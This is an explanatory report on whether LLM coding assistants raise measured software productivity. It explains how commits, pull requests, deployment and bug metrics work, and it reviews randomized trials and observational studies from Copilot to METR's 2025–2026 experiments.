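# Do LLM coding assistants show up in measured software productivity? Output, bug rates and shipping speed since 2023

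## How software is made and what gets counted

Coding assistants are programs that suggest, write or submit code for a programmer. Current ones run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT, and most programmers have started using them since 2023. Their effect on productivity is hard to measure. Software has no natural unit of output, like a tonne of steel. Writing code is only one part of the job, so a tool can halve coding time without getting new features to customers any sooner. Developers also chose when and how to use the tools, in years when much else about their work was changing, so a rise or fall in any figure may have several causes.

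### One feature, from idea to use

Customers of a small bookkeeping program might ask to download their invoices as a spreadsheet. Someone on the team writes up the request as an *issue*, an entry in the team's task tracker. The team can count the issues it opens and closes and time how long each stays open, but one issue may be a spelling mistake and another a month of work.

A developer takes the issue and makes a *branch*, a separate version of the code where changes don't affect colleagues' work. Suppose the export button takes 180 new lines in four files. At this step, you can count lines added, files changed and hours spent.

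Developers save their work as *commits*, bundles of related changes that each carry a short description and can be undone later. Commits have no fixed size, so the button might take one developer three commits and another one or ten. Counting rules vary as well. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting software projects, and counted only commits on the main branches of public projects. Totals for the whole site also differ widely. For 2025, GitHub's *Octoverse* report gives nearly 1 billion commits, while *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, gives close to 5 billion. In April 2026 Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, said that commits were running at 275 million a week, a pace of 14 billion a year, compared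 with 1 billion in all of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Both of Daigle's figures come from GitHub and point to a real surge, but totals from different sources can't safely be compared.

When the button works, the developer opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the commits into the main code. A colleague reads the changes, asks for corrections and approves them, and one of the two then merges the code. A team can count the pull requests opened and merged, and can time the wait for a review. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies of coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found that measures with similar names can differ. Some researchers time a pull request until approval and others until merging, which may come later.

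Users don't get the merged button until the team *deploys* it, installing the new code on the live system (which engineers call "production"), or packages it with other changes into a *release*, a numbered version with a list of what is new. A team may deploy a website many times a day without ever numbering its versions, while a phone app goes out in releases. Many firms track this step with measures from DORA, a Google research programme on how teams deliver software. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines *change lead time* as the time from commit to deployment, and *deployment frequency* as the number of deployments in a period. Both describe a team's *throughput*, how much work it completes or deploys in a given time.

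Finally, customers use the button or ignore it. App stores record downloads and ratings, and a web service can log how many people press the button. But people may download a program and then stop using it, and companies seldom publish figures for software that only their own staff use.

Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a hierarchy that runs from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and finally releases. At each level, people have to check, coordinate or make decisions before the output can be used at the next, so ten times as much code does not necessarily lead to ten times as many releases. The share of a gain at one level that carries over to the next is called the *pass-through*.

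### Three generations of tools

GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. It was an *autocomplete* tool that suggested the next lines as developers typed, and they could accept the suggestion or keep typing. Cursor followed in March 2023 and Amazon's CodeWhisperer in April. By then programmers were also pasting in code from chatbots, and in September 2023 Copilot and Cursor added a chat window inside the editor. Demirer and colleagues leave chat out of their comparison because people use chatbots on many platforms and for many things besides code.

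*Interactive agents* arrived in early 2025. The developer describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the code and its tests, and revises the result. The developer watches the agent work and approves or rejects its changes. Cursor and Copilot offer agents inside the editor. Developers usually start Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from a command line or a separate window.

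On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced an *autonomous agent*. A developer assigns it an issue as they would to a colleague. The agent works alone on a remote machine, makes its own commits and returns a draft pull request, which the developer can merge or send back for changes. Codex and Claude Code can also work this way, so the boundary between interactive and autonomous use now depends mostly on how big the task is and how closely the developer supervises it.

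The generations of tools enter production at different levels, which affects how to interpret the counts. Autocomplete adds lines. An interactive agent produces lines and whole files, and can help a person with commits and pull requests by summarising the changes. An autonomous agent produces the commits and pull requests itself. If a team adopts an autonomous agent and its pull requests double, part of that rise is the tool's own output, so the rise is weak evidence that more software reached anyone. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, which covers tools up to early 2026, the steps above the pull request still depend on people alone.

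### Output per hour, without a unit of output

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, measures productivity as real output (the quantity of goods and services, with price changes taken out) divided by hours worked. Those hours include coffee breaks and machine downtime. By the same logic, they should include the time a developer spends waiting for an agent and the time a colleague spends on review. If an assistant saves a developer two hours on a change but adds three hours to the reviewer's work, productivity has fallen, even though timing only the developer would show a gain.

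Output is the harder half of the productivity ratio to measure. Mohamed, Assi and Guizani (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity*, find that decades of research have produced no universal definition of developer productivity and no consensus on how to measure it. Researchers and managers long relied on lines of code per unit of time. Shustek (2010), in *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code*, recounts a well-known objection to that measure. In 1982, managers on Apple's Lisa computer project began asking programmers to report how many lines they had written each week. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the Lisa's drawing software, making it six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter. He entered "-2000" on the form, so work that had greatly improved the product counted as negative output. After a few more weeks, the managers stopped asking for the form.

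AI tools have made the opposite case common. In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one participant described an organisation whose AI-written code had gone from roughly 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, about 45 times the earlier rate. The participant could not put a monetary value on those lines, so the organisation could not tell whether the code was worth anything.

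Many researchers now measure several things at once with the SPACE framework, which covers developers' satisfaction, the performance of what they build, their activity (such as commits and pull requests), their communication, and the efficiency of their work. But using many measures makes studies harder to compare. Wittig and colleagues found 187 different markers of productivity in their 45 studies, and a typical study used about five. Even "task completion time" could mean measured seconds, a percentage change, or a developer's agreement with a questionnaire statement, so two studies can often be compared only on the direction of an effect, not its size. Results based on developers' opinions were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests gave noticeably more neutral and negative findings.

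### Four meanings of quality

More code per hour is no gain if the code is bad, but "bad" can mean several things. If the export button writes dates in the wrong order for customers in some countries, *Chapter 10* of SWEBOK, the IEEE Computer Society's reference guide to software engineering, would call the developer's slip an *error* and the wrong instruction it leaves in the code a *fault*, the formal name for a bug. A *failure* occurs when the program does the wrong thing. The fault is there from the first commit, but no failure occurs until a customer in one of those countries exports an invoice. Testers and reviewers catch some faults. Researchers who compare hundreds of projects usually rely on *static analysis*, which uses a program to examine code without running it and list possible faults as warnings. This method misses many faults, and some of its warnings are harmless.

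A *reported bug* is a fault that someone has noticed and taken the trouble to report. A popular program with few faults can therefore collect more reports than a poor one that nobody uses.

An *incident* is a failure in running software that affects service and needs a response. An export that overloaded the server and locked customers out would qualify, though wrong dates might not. Google Cloud describes an incident as "something user-visible goes wrong", but the word has no fixed meaning in the industry. In a short note, *What's an incident?* (2025), the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs says its staff have watched engineers argue, in the middle of a problem, over whether it met their organisation's threshold. Declaring an incident brings extra help, but also paperwork and substantial later work. Because thresholds differ, two firms' incident counts are hard to compare, and one firm's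 count can change because its threshold did.

Code can work perfectly and still be hard to change later. Suppose a hurried developer copies the export code into three other screens. Customers see nothing wrong, but when the tax authority changes the invoice format a year later, someone must find and alter all four copies. SWEBOK lists maintainability, or how easily code can be changed, as a characteristic of software quality, alongside reliability and security. Researchers estimate this future work in different ways. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) uses a program called SonarQube to measure each project's maintainability monthly through static-analysis warnings, the density of duplicated lines, and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. Other studies track *code churn*, which is code that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding it, though they define "soon"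 differently.

Some of the disagreement over AI-written code comes from these different meanings. Mohamed and colleagues reviewed 39 studies, all from before 2025, and concluded that the effect of LLM assistants on code quality was unresolved. They found contradictory results that depended on context and on how each study judged quality.

### Counts and rates

A count of bugs is also different from a rate, and the rate depends on what the count is divided by. A hypothetical team of ten writes 100,000 lines in a year, in 1,000 changes, for 5,000 users, and receives 200 bug reports. The next year, with AI tools, the same ten people write 200,000 lines in 1,300 changes for 7,500 users, and receive 300 reports. The number of reports rises by half, but reports per thousand lines fall from 2 to 1.5. Reports per change rise from 0.20 to 0.23, reports per developer rise from 20 to 30, and reports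 per thousand users stay at 40.

All of these figures are correct, and a vendor or a critic could pick whichever supports their case. Dividing by lines makes any tool that writes longer code look better, because the extra lines lower the bug rate. Dividing by changes is a better test of whether an AI-written change is riskier than a human one. Bugs per developer shows how much repair work each person has, and bugs per user is the closest of these to what customers experience. Failures per hour of use, which SWEBOK calls failure intensity, is closer still, but outsiders rarely have the data to calculate it.

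DORA's best-known quality measure, the *change failure rate*, is the share of deployments that need immediate repair, usually by a quick fix or a rollback to the previous version. A team that deploys twice as often at the same rate therefore has twice as many failures to deal with. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) describes how DORA's definitions have changed. Until 2023, DORA's recovery measure included both failures caused by software changes and others, such as data-centre outages. Its replacement, *failed deployment recovery time*, covers only failures caused by software changes, so recovery times from 2022 and 2024 may measure different things. In 2024 DORA also added a *deployment rework rate*, the share of deployments that are unplanned and follow from an incident.

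The table lists the main measures used in studies of AI coding tools. The misreadings in its last column can occur even when staff have no target that gives them a reason to inflate the measure.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Hours from the start to the end of one piece of work | Often omits review and later repair; studies stop the clock at different points |
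| Lines of code | Volume of code added | Rises with padding and copying; better code may be shorter |
| Commits | How often developers save a bundle of changes | Size depends on habit; counters include different projects |
| Pull requests merged | Proposals that entered the main code | Agents open them directly; splitting work into smaller pieces raises the count |
| Change lead time | Time from commit to live system | Leaves out the planning and writing that come before the commit |
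| Deployment frequency | How often new code goes live | A trivial change counts as much as a large one |
| Releases | Numbered versions that users can get | Most developers make none in a given week, so data are thin; many websites never number versions |
| New applications | Programs that appear in a store for the first time | Many may have almost no users; internal software is missing |
| Downloads and ratings | Public uptake | Discovery takes time; a download is not continued use |
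| Output per hour worked | Real value produced for the labour used | Needs a value for software, which is hard to set for programs that firms never sell |
| Static-analysis warnings | Possible faults in the code | Some are harmless; many real faults trigger none |
| Duplication, complexity, code churn | Likely cost of later changes | Definitions of churn differ; rewriting can be an improvement |
| Reported bugs | Faults that somebody noticed and described | More users produce more reports |
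| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that need a fix or rollback | Can hold steady while the number of failures climbs |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to repair a bad deployment | Figures from before 2023 use another definition |
| Incidents | Failures that affected service and drew a response | Each organisation sets its own threshold |

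## What randomized experiments found about time per task

If a firm lets its programmers choose whether to use a coding assistant, and a year later the users finish tasks a fifth faster than their colleagues, the assistant may have made them faster. But they may already have been faster programmers, or they may have used the assistant only for tasks that suited it. Nobody can observe how long the same person would have taken on the same task without the tool, so records of what people chose can't show whether the assistant caused the difference.

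In a randomized experiment, developers don't choose whether to use the tool. Researchers assign it at random, either to some of the developers or to some of each developer's tasks. Skill, enthusiasm and task difficulty then differ between the two groups only by luck, and those differences tend to shrink as the number of people or tasks grows. Any difference between the groups' averages comes from the tool or from chance. Researchers show how much chance could matter with a *95% confidence interval*, a range built so that it would contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeats of the experiment. If the range includes zero, researchers can't rule out that the tool makes no difference.

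Random assignment prevents self-selection only if developers stay in their assigned groups. When some drop out, ignore the tool or use it despite being assigned to work without it, the comparison again depends partly on their choices. Most trials of coding assistants have had some problem of this kind.

### One task, the same for everyone

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. Each had to write a toy JavaScript version of an HTTP server, the kind of program that sends web pages to browsers. It only had to read a request as text and produce the right reply. The researchers timed each participant from opening the task until the code passed twelve automatic tests, and pay rose from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within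 half an hour.

The 45 people in the Copilot group watched a one-minute video about the tool. The other 50 worked without it but otherwise as they liked, and could search the web. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group took 161, which is 55.8% less time with Copilot (confidence interval 21% to 89%). Only 35 people in each group finished, so the averages leave out ten people from the Copilot group and fifteen from the other. If those people were mostly slow workers, the comparison understates how much time Copilot saved. Three of the paper's four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

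In June and July 2024, Google researchers ran an experiment designed to be closer to office work, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). They gave 96 of the company's engineers ten unfamiliar files of code, 474 lines in all. The engineers had to add a service that logs messages from an invented product, update the tests and get them all to pass. Half could use three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its surroundings, and one that edits code based on written instructions.

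The AI group averaged 96 minutes, 16% less than the other group's 114. Adjusting for seniority and for how many hours a day each engineer normally codes raised the estimate to 21%, but the interval ran from about 40% less time to 3% more. Only the unadjusted difference was statistically significant. Paradis and colleagues acknowledged the risk of bias in judging their own team's tools. They attributed the difference between their result and the Copilot trial's mainly to the participants, since freelancers vary far more in experience than Google engineers do. Less experienced developers seemed to gain more in the Copilot trial, while more senior ones seemed to gain more at Google, but neither pattern was statistically significant.

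### Offering a tool and using it

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) counted the pull requests each developer completed per week, because developers doing their ordinary jobs have no common task to time. It used data from three companies that gave Copilot to a random selection of staff while deciding how widely to adopt it. Microsoft's trial began in September 2022 with 1,746 people, and Accenture's in July 2023 with 320. A large, unnamed electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers in random order during the autumn of 2023. After exclusions, such as Microsoft staff who turned out not to be software developers, 4,867 people remained.

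Many people who were offered a coding assistant ignored the offer. Two weeks into Microsoft's trial, 8.5% of the people with access had signed up, and two reminder emails the following February raised that to 42.5%. Accenture added training and asked managers to encourage use, but its take-up still levelled off at a little over 60%. Comparing everyone who got an offer with everyone who did not keeps the groups random, but it dilutes the effect by including people who never opened the tool. Comparing users with non-users avoids that dilution, but the groups are no longer random because users chose themselves.

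Researchers can estimate a tool's effect on the people who take it up by scaling up the difference in output between the group offered it and the group not offered it. Suppose that offering a tool raises a group's average output by 10%, and that 40% of the group take it up because of the offer. If the offer affects only those people, their output must have risen by 25% on average. Statisticians call the 10% the *intention-to-treat* effect and the 25% the *local average treatment effect*, "local" because it covers only the people whom the offer persuaded. A manager buying licences for everyone should expect a gain of roughly 10%, at least until more staff take up the tool, while the 25% is more relevant to a developer who plans to use it.

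Across the three companies, the estimated effect of the coding assistant was a 26% rise in weekly pull requests, with an interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% for Microsoft, 18% for Accenture and 54% for the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates are imprecise even with thousands of developers, because a typical developer completes no pull requests in most weeks. Accenture had also abandoned a second trial after layoffs hit 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was a 39% fall, which is too uncertain to mean much alone, but including it lowers the pooled estimate from 26% to 21%.

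Cui and colleagues also estimated the gains without using the random assignment, by *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. This gave a gain of 8% at Microsoft, compared with 27% in the experiment, and 53% at Accenture, compared with 18%. The experimental figures are noisy, so part of the disagreement may be chance. But because the non-randomized estimate was lower at one firm and higher at the other, no single correction would fix both.

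At Accenture, the success rate of builds (attempts to turn code into a program that runs) fell by 17% among Copilot users, but at Microsoft reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests. Less experienced developers adopted the tool more often and gained more from it. Microsoft ended its trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access.

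### METR's first trial: 19% more time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid two weaknesses of this earlier work. A simple HTTP server resembles much of the code language models are trained on, so testing with one may overstate how much the tool helps. Counts of pull requests can rise because developers split their work into smaller pieces. METR's study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), therefore timed developers on real work whose content they had fixed in advance.

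Sixteen experienced open-source developers took part and were paid $150 an hour. Each worked in a repository they had helped maintain for five years on average. The repositories were on average ten years old, with 1.1 million lines of code, and their reviewers had high standards. Each developer listed real tasks, mostly fixes or new features of up to two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

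Developers could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 of the tasks. They mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time, and the researchers supplied subscriptions and basic training. On the other 110 tasks, they worked without generative AI. Developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested to their pull requests.

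Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The 19% estimate adjusts for this using forecasts that developers made before the assignment. It measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, just as the company trials measure the effect of being offered it, although developers did use AI on about 84% of the permitted tasks for which the researchers had checked recordings. In these recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. The share they spent prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it more than offset that reduction, and the share of time with nothing happening on screen also rose.

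Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside forecasters were further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts a cut of 38%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calculates that a task a developer expected to take 100 minutes without AI and 76 with it took 119 with it, 56% over the estimate.

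Forecasts for individual tasks tracked the real times fairly well, with AI and without (a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect), but the developers were wrong about what AI changed. Participants in the 2022 Copilot trial erred in the other direction, guessing a gain of 35%, well below the measured one. People in the comparison group, who had only watched a one-minute video about the tool, gave the same average guess as people who had just spent an hour using it. Developers' estimates of time saved may therefore reflect what they expected of the tool more than what happened, which weakens any survey that asks for them.

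### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues went through twenty possible explanations with the recordings, interviews and comparisons between subsets of tasks. They found support for five.

Two explanations for the slowdown concern the developers themselves. They knew their code so well that AI could add little, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task where they rated themselves most expert. They found AI useful on unfamiliar work. One developer who was new to a feature of the Git version-control system estimated that AI had saved three hours. The developers also expected too much of AI, which may explain why they kept using it although they didn't have to.

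The rest concern the code and the AI. Developers reported that the models did worse in large, complicated projects, sometimes changing code unrelated to the request. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to AI code. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time on tasks with AI. Much of what a maintainer knows about a project, such as which odd-looking line keeps an old version working, is not written down, so the model could not take it into account.

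The evidence for nine other explanations was mixed or missing. One was that AI leads people to do more than the task requires. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, though that could be due to chance, and those who reported expanding their tasks were slowed less than the others. Another was inexperience with Cursor, which only 44% had used before. However, developers with earlier experience showed a similar slowdown, and the first 30 to 50 hours of use brought no clear improvement. A third was that developers gave up some speed for ease, since several described working with AI as less effort.

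The researchers judged the remaining six explanations unlikely. Cheating, for instance, appeared in only 3 of 54 recordings, and other ways of measuring time or estimating the effect still showed a slowdown. They warned against relying on any single explanation, because 246 tasks are too few to analyze subsets with confidence. They thought the same tools might greatly speed up work on small new projects or in code that a developer doesn't know.

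### METR's second trial: a smaller number and a broken method

The tools improved quickly in 2025, and METR started a second trial that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The design was the same, with each task randomized, but the pay had dropped to $50 an hour, and many participants now worked with agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

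With AI, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time per task (interval −38% to +9%), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone shows that AI saved time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new data as a sign of "material acceleration" from recent models. This interpretation relies more on what participants told the researchers and on problems with the trial than on the two estimates.

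The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them turned down the study because they would have had to do half their work without it, and the lower pay made refusing easier. METR was therefore missing many of the developers who expected the most from the tools. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One held back any task that would take AI two hours and the developer twenty.

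Both habits lower the measured saving. If a developer has ten tasks, seven might take an hour each with or without AI, while the other three take five hours each by hand and one hour each with AI. AI then cuts the total from 22 hours to 10, a saving of 55%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

How far the real estimates fall short depends on how well developers can tell where AI will help. The first trial gives reason to doubt that they can tell well, because its participants were wrong about the direction of the average effect. That trial also had some of the same problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they, too, had held back important or daunting tasks. If AI would have helped with those tasks, the 19% estimate also somewhat overstates the slowdown.

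Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the measured average time without AI would be too short, which would again understate the time AI saved.

Time per task is hard to measure when developers run several agents at once, and the error could go either way. A developer who works on one task while an agent runs on another may log the same hour twice, which makes AI look slower than it is. One who logs only the minutes spent typing instructions leaves out the time spent supervising, which makes AI look faster. It is just as hard to tell which way other changes bias the results. Some participants had shifted towards the kinds of task that agents do well, and a large time saving on work they would otherwise have skipped is worth less than it looks. Some said that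 the quality of the result differed between conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote.

METR concluded that the estimates were probably a lower bound on the gain to these developers, and only very weak evidence of its size. The trial suggests that experienced open-source developers were probably faster with AI by late 2025, but it does not show by how much.

### From time per task to output per hour

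If the time per task changes by a fraction *r*, output per hour changes by 1/(1 + *r*) − 1, which is a different percentage. A developer who takes 19% more time per task finishes 100/1.19, or 84, tasks in the hours that used to be enough for 100, so output per hour falls by 16%. When time per task falls, output per hour rises by a larger percentage. The Copilot trial's 55.8% cut in time means 1/0.442, or 2.26, times the output per hour, a gain of 126%. The table applies the formula to each estimate and to the ends of its interval.

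| Trial | Change in time per task | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | −56% (−89% to −21%) | +126% (+27% to +809%) |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | −21% (−40% to +3%) | +27% (−3% to +67%) |
| METR, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | −16% (−28% to −2%) |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | +22% (−8% to +61%) |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | +4% (−8% to +18%) |

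Google's trial found a 21% cut in time per task, and the three company trials found a 26% rise in completed work. These results are almost the same, because 21% less time per task means 27% more output per hour. The agreement is partly luck, since both intervals are wide, and a weekly count of pull requests measures output per hour only if people's hours stayed the same. The top of the Copilot interval is a ninefold gain, which mostly reflects how imprecise an estimate based on 70 finishers on one task is.

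The conversion also assumes that the finished work is equally good and that the measured time includes all the labour, including a colleague's review. It covers only the hours developers spend on such tasks, which for most are well short of a full week. Time per task also doesn't measure what a developer learns. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomized trial with 52 developers, found that those with AI help scored lower on a comprehension test, except when they had used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. Someone who saves an hour today but understands the code less well may lose some of that time at the next change. Studies of whole projects capture more of these effects, though observational estimates also show a far larger rise in code written than in software released.

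### Trials since February 2026

METR's next study dropped the no-AI condition, which developers had come to refuse. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of *active human time*, a less ambiguous measure when agents work in the background, to make a script that trains a language model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, or 45% less time. That is a large gain between two generations of model, on a task with a clear numerical goal. It can't be added to the earlier results, because no one has measured how Opus 4.6 compares with no AI on this task.

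Small studies still compare working with AI to working without it. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a company's robotics developers switched between using an agent and working without AI on two "focus days". The agent matched or beat unaided work on both days in only one task, which involved highly repetitive code. The researchers had expected it to do better, because a model had handled key steps of the same tasks in their earlier tests. They attributed the result largely to the developers' inexperience with agents, and the agent's shortfall in code quality and readability did narrow by the second day. In METR's first trial, by contrast, practice had made no clear difference.

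Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (7 December 2026) reports a larger experiment on people who write code for research and not for a living. Researchers gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code and followed them and a comparison group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers, although six months is a short time to produce a paper. The groups also differed less in their use of AI than the design suggests, because 35% of the comparison group used AI they had found elsewhere for data analysis, compared with 42% of the group with free access.

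## How to tell an effect of AI from everything else that changed

Randomized trials have covered a few thousand developers at most, and many developers now refuse to work without AI. Most evidence on commits, releases and bugs therefore comes from records of people who chose their own tools. To find a tool's effect from these records, researchers must estimate what the same people would have done without it.

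### Before and after, with a comparison group

A group of 100 developers might average 10 commits a week each in the three months before they start using a coding agent, and 16 in the three months after. A before-and-after comparison would put the agent's effect at a 60% gain. That is right only if they would otherwise have stayed at 10, and a new product or a looming deadline could have raised their output anyway.

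Difference-in-differences uses people who did not adopt the tool to estimate how much adopters' output would have changed without it. Suppose developers who adopted a coding agent went from 10 commits a week to 16, while developers who did not went from 8 to 10 over the same months. Subtracting the second group's rise of 2 from the adopters' rise of 6 leaves an effect of 4 commits a week. Without the agent the adopters would have reached 12, so the gain is 33%.

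This calculation rests on the *parallel trends* assumption that, without the tool, the adopters' output would have changed by as much as the other group's did. The groups can start at different levels, because the subtraction removes any fixed gap. But researchers then have to choose between measuring the change in commits and measuring it as a percentage, because the assumption can hold for only one of the two. The comparison group grew by 2 commits, or 25%. If the adopters would also have grown by 25%, they would have reached 12.5 commits, and the agent's effect is 28%.

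Nobody can test the parallel trends assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened without the tool. Researchers instead check whether the two groups moved together before adoption, which they call a *pre-trend test*. Passing makes the assumption more plausible, but the test can't detect another change that happened in the same month as adoption.

### Matching, month by month

The comparison group in the example was less active from the start, and busier developers may work on faster-growing projects. Researchers can instead match each adopter with a non-adopter who has a similar recent history. Suppose these matched developers also averaged 10 commits before, and 13 afterwards. The estimated effect shrinks to 3 commits, or 23%, and both versions of parallel trends give the same estimate because the groups started at the same level.

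An *event study* lines up the records by time since each person adopted the tool and reports the gap in every period. These are the same invented developers, in commits per week:

| Month relative to adoption | Adopters | Matched developers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third before | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Second before | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Last before | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| First after | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| Second after | 15 | 13 | 2 |
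| Third after | 14 | 13 | 1 |

The rows before adoption are the pre-trend test. The rows after it show that the average gain of 3 commits was mostly a burst in the first month. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a similar burst in open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor. Lines added rose by 29% on average, but the gain was significant only in the first two months.

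A matched comparison also assumes that no unseen difference affects both which projects adopt the tool and how their output later changes. He and colleagues estimated each project's probability of adopting Cursor from its age and its monthly activity over the previous half-year. They then paired each of 806 adopting projects with the three most similar non-adopters in the same programming language. The monthly history helps because, of two projects equally active in one month, one may be growing and the other declining. Given one adopter and one non-adopter at random, the model would assign the adopter the higher probability 83% to 91% of the time, against 50% for guessing. He and colleagues treat this as a sign of a good model, but it also means that the adopters were unusual. They accept that differences in expertise or team practice may remain after matching.

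Developers adopt AI tools in different months, so someone who adopts in December can serve as a comparison for a June adopter until then. The older standard formula for such data also used the June adopters, who were already using the tool, as a baseline for the December ones. If the June group's gain was still growing, the formula subtracted that growth from the December group's effect. He et al. avoid this by fitting their model only to months without Cursor, using it to predict the outcome without Cursor in each later month, and subtracting that prediction from the actual outcome.

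*Coding Beyond Your Training* (Quispe, 2026) compares developers who had adopted Claude Code with those who had not yet adopted it, in a group of 5,838, and estimates a gain of 41 commits a month. Future adopters are a sensible comparison because they eventually chose the same tool. But the paper dates adoption from a developer's first commit with Claude as co-author, so every adopter has at least one commit in the month of adoption, whether or not the tool raised their output.

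The averaging method also affects the result. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 40 to 44, the average of their percentage gains is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 14%. Demirer and colleagues use the average of individual gains, which describes a typical developer better than it describes total output.

### Who adopts, and when

Differences between adopters and others distort a comparison most when there is no data from before adoption. *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* (Arcolano) compared more than 700 customers of Jellyfish, a company that sells engineering analytics, from November 2025 to January 2026. Companies where at least three-quarters of engineers used AI regularly shipped up to 56% more *epics* (large pieces of planned work) per engineer than companies where fewer than a quarter did. But they may have shipped more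 before they had AI. Well-run firms probably adopt new tools early, which would make AI's effect look larger than it is.

The bias can also make AI's effect look smaller than it is. In Microsoft's Copilot trial, the non-randomized estimate was well below the experimental one, and in METR's second trial, the developers who expected the most from AI did not take part.

Besides matching, researchers can ignore who adopted AI and compare people whose work suits it more with people whose work suits it less. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) does this for developers on the open-source projects of US public companies, before and after Copilot's launch. Developers' own choices about adopting AI then don't affect the comparison. The comparison still depends on nothing else in 2022 having affected the two groups differently, and 2022 was an eventful year for software companies.

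Finding comparison developers who are at the same point in their work is harder than finding developers who are similar. Developers often try a new tool as they start a big piece of work, when their output would have jumped anyway. Matching on output in earlier months misses this, because the busy spell has not begun. In the invented example, suppose we match adopters only with developers who were also starting a busy spell. These developers average 17 commits in the first month after the adoption date, compared with 13 for the earlier comparison group, so the gap between them and the adopters falls from 6 commits to 2. Over three months, the estimated gain drops from 23% to 12%.

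Demirer and colleagues therefore require each match to have opened a pull request on the adoption date. A pull request is a weaker sign of a coming busy spell than a new subscription, so they also ran the same analysis on two coding tools without AI. They also put more weight on later weeks. They estimated that autocomplete raised commits by 61% over the first ten weeks and by 36% in weeks 21 to 30.

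### Comparison groups that use AI unseen

The public record doesn't show whether a developer typed code or pasted it from a chatbot. If people in the comparison group use AI, their gains raise the baseline and shrink the measured effect. If half the matched developers in the example had used AI undetected all along, and had gained as much as the adopters, the true effect would be 26%, more than twice the measured 12%.

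He et al. found possible traces of other AI tools in 382 of their 806 Cursor projects. They interpret their estimates as the effect of Cursor compared with ordinary practice, in which many people already used Copilot or ChatGPT. When they left out projects with visible signs of other tools, the estimated effects grew slightly.

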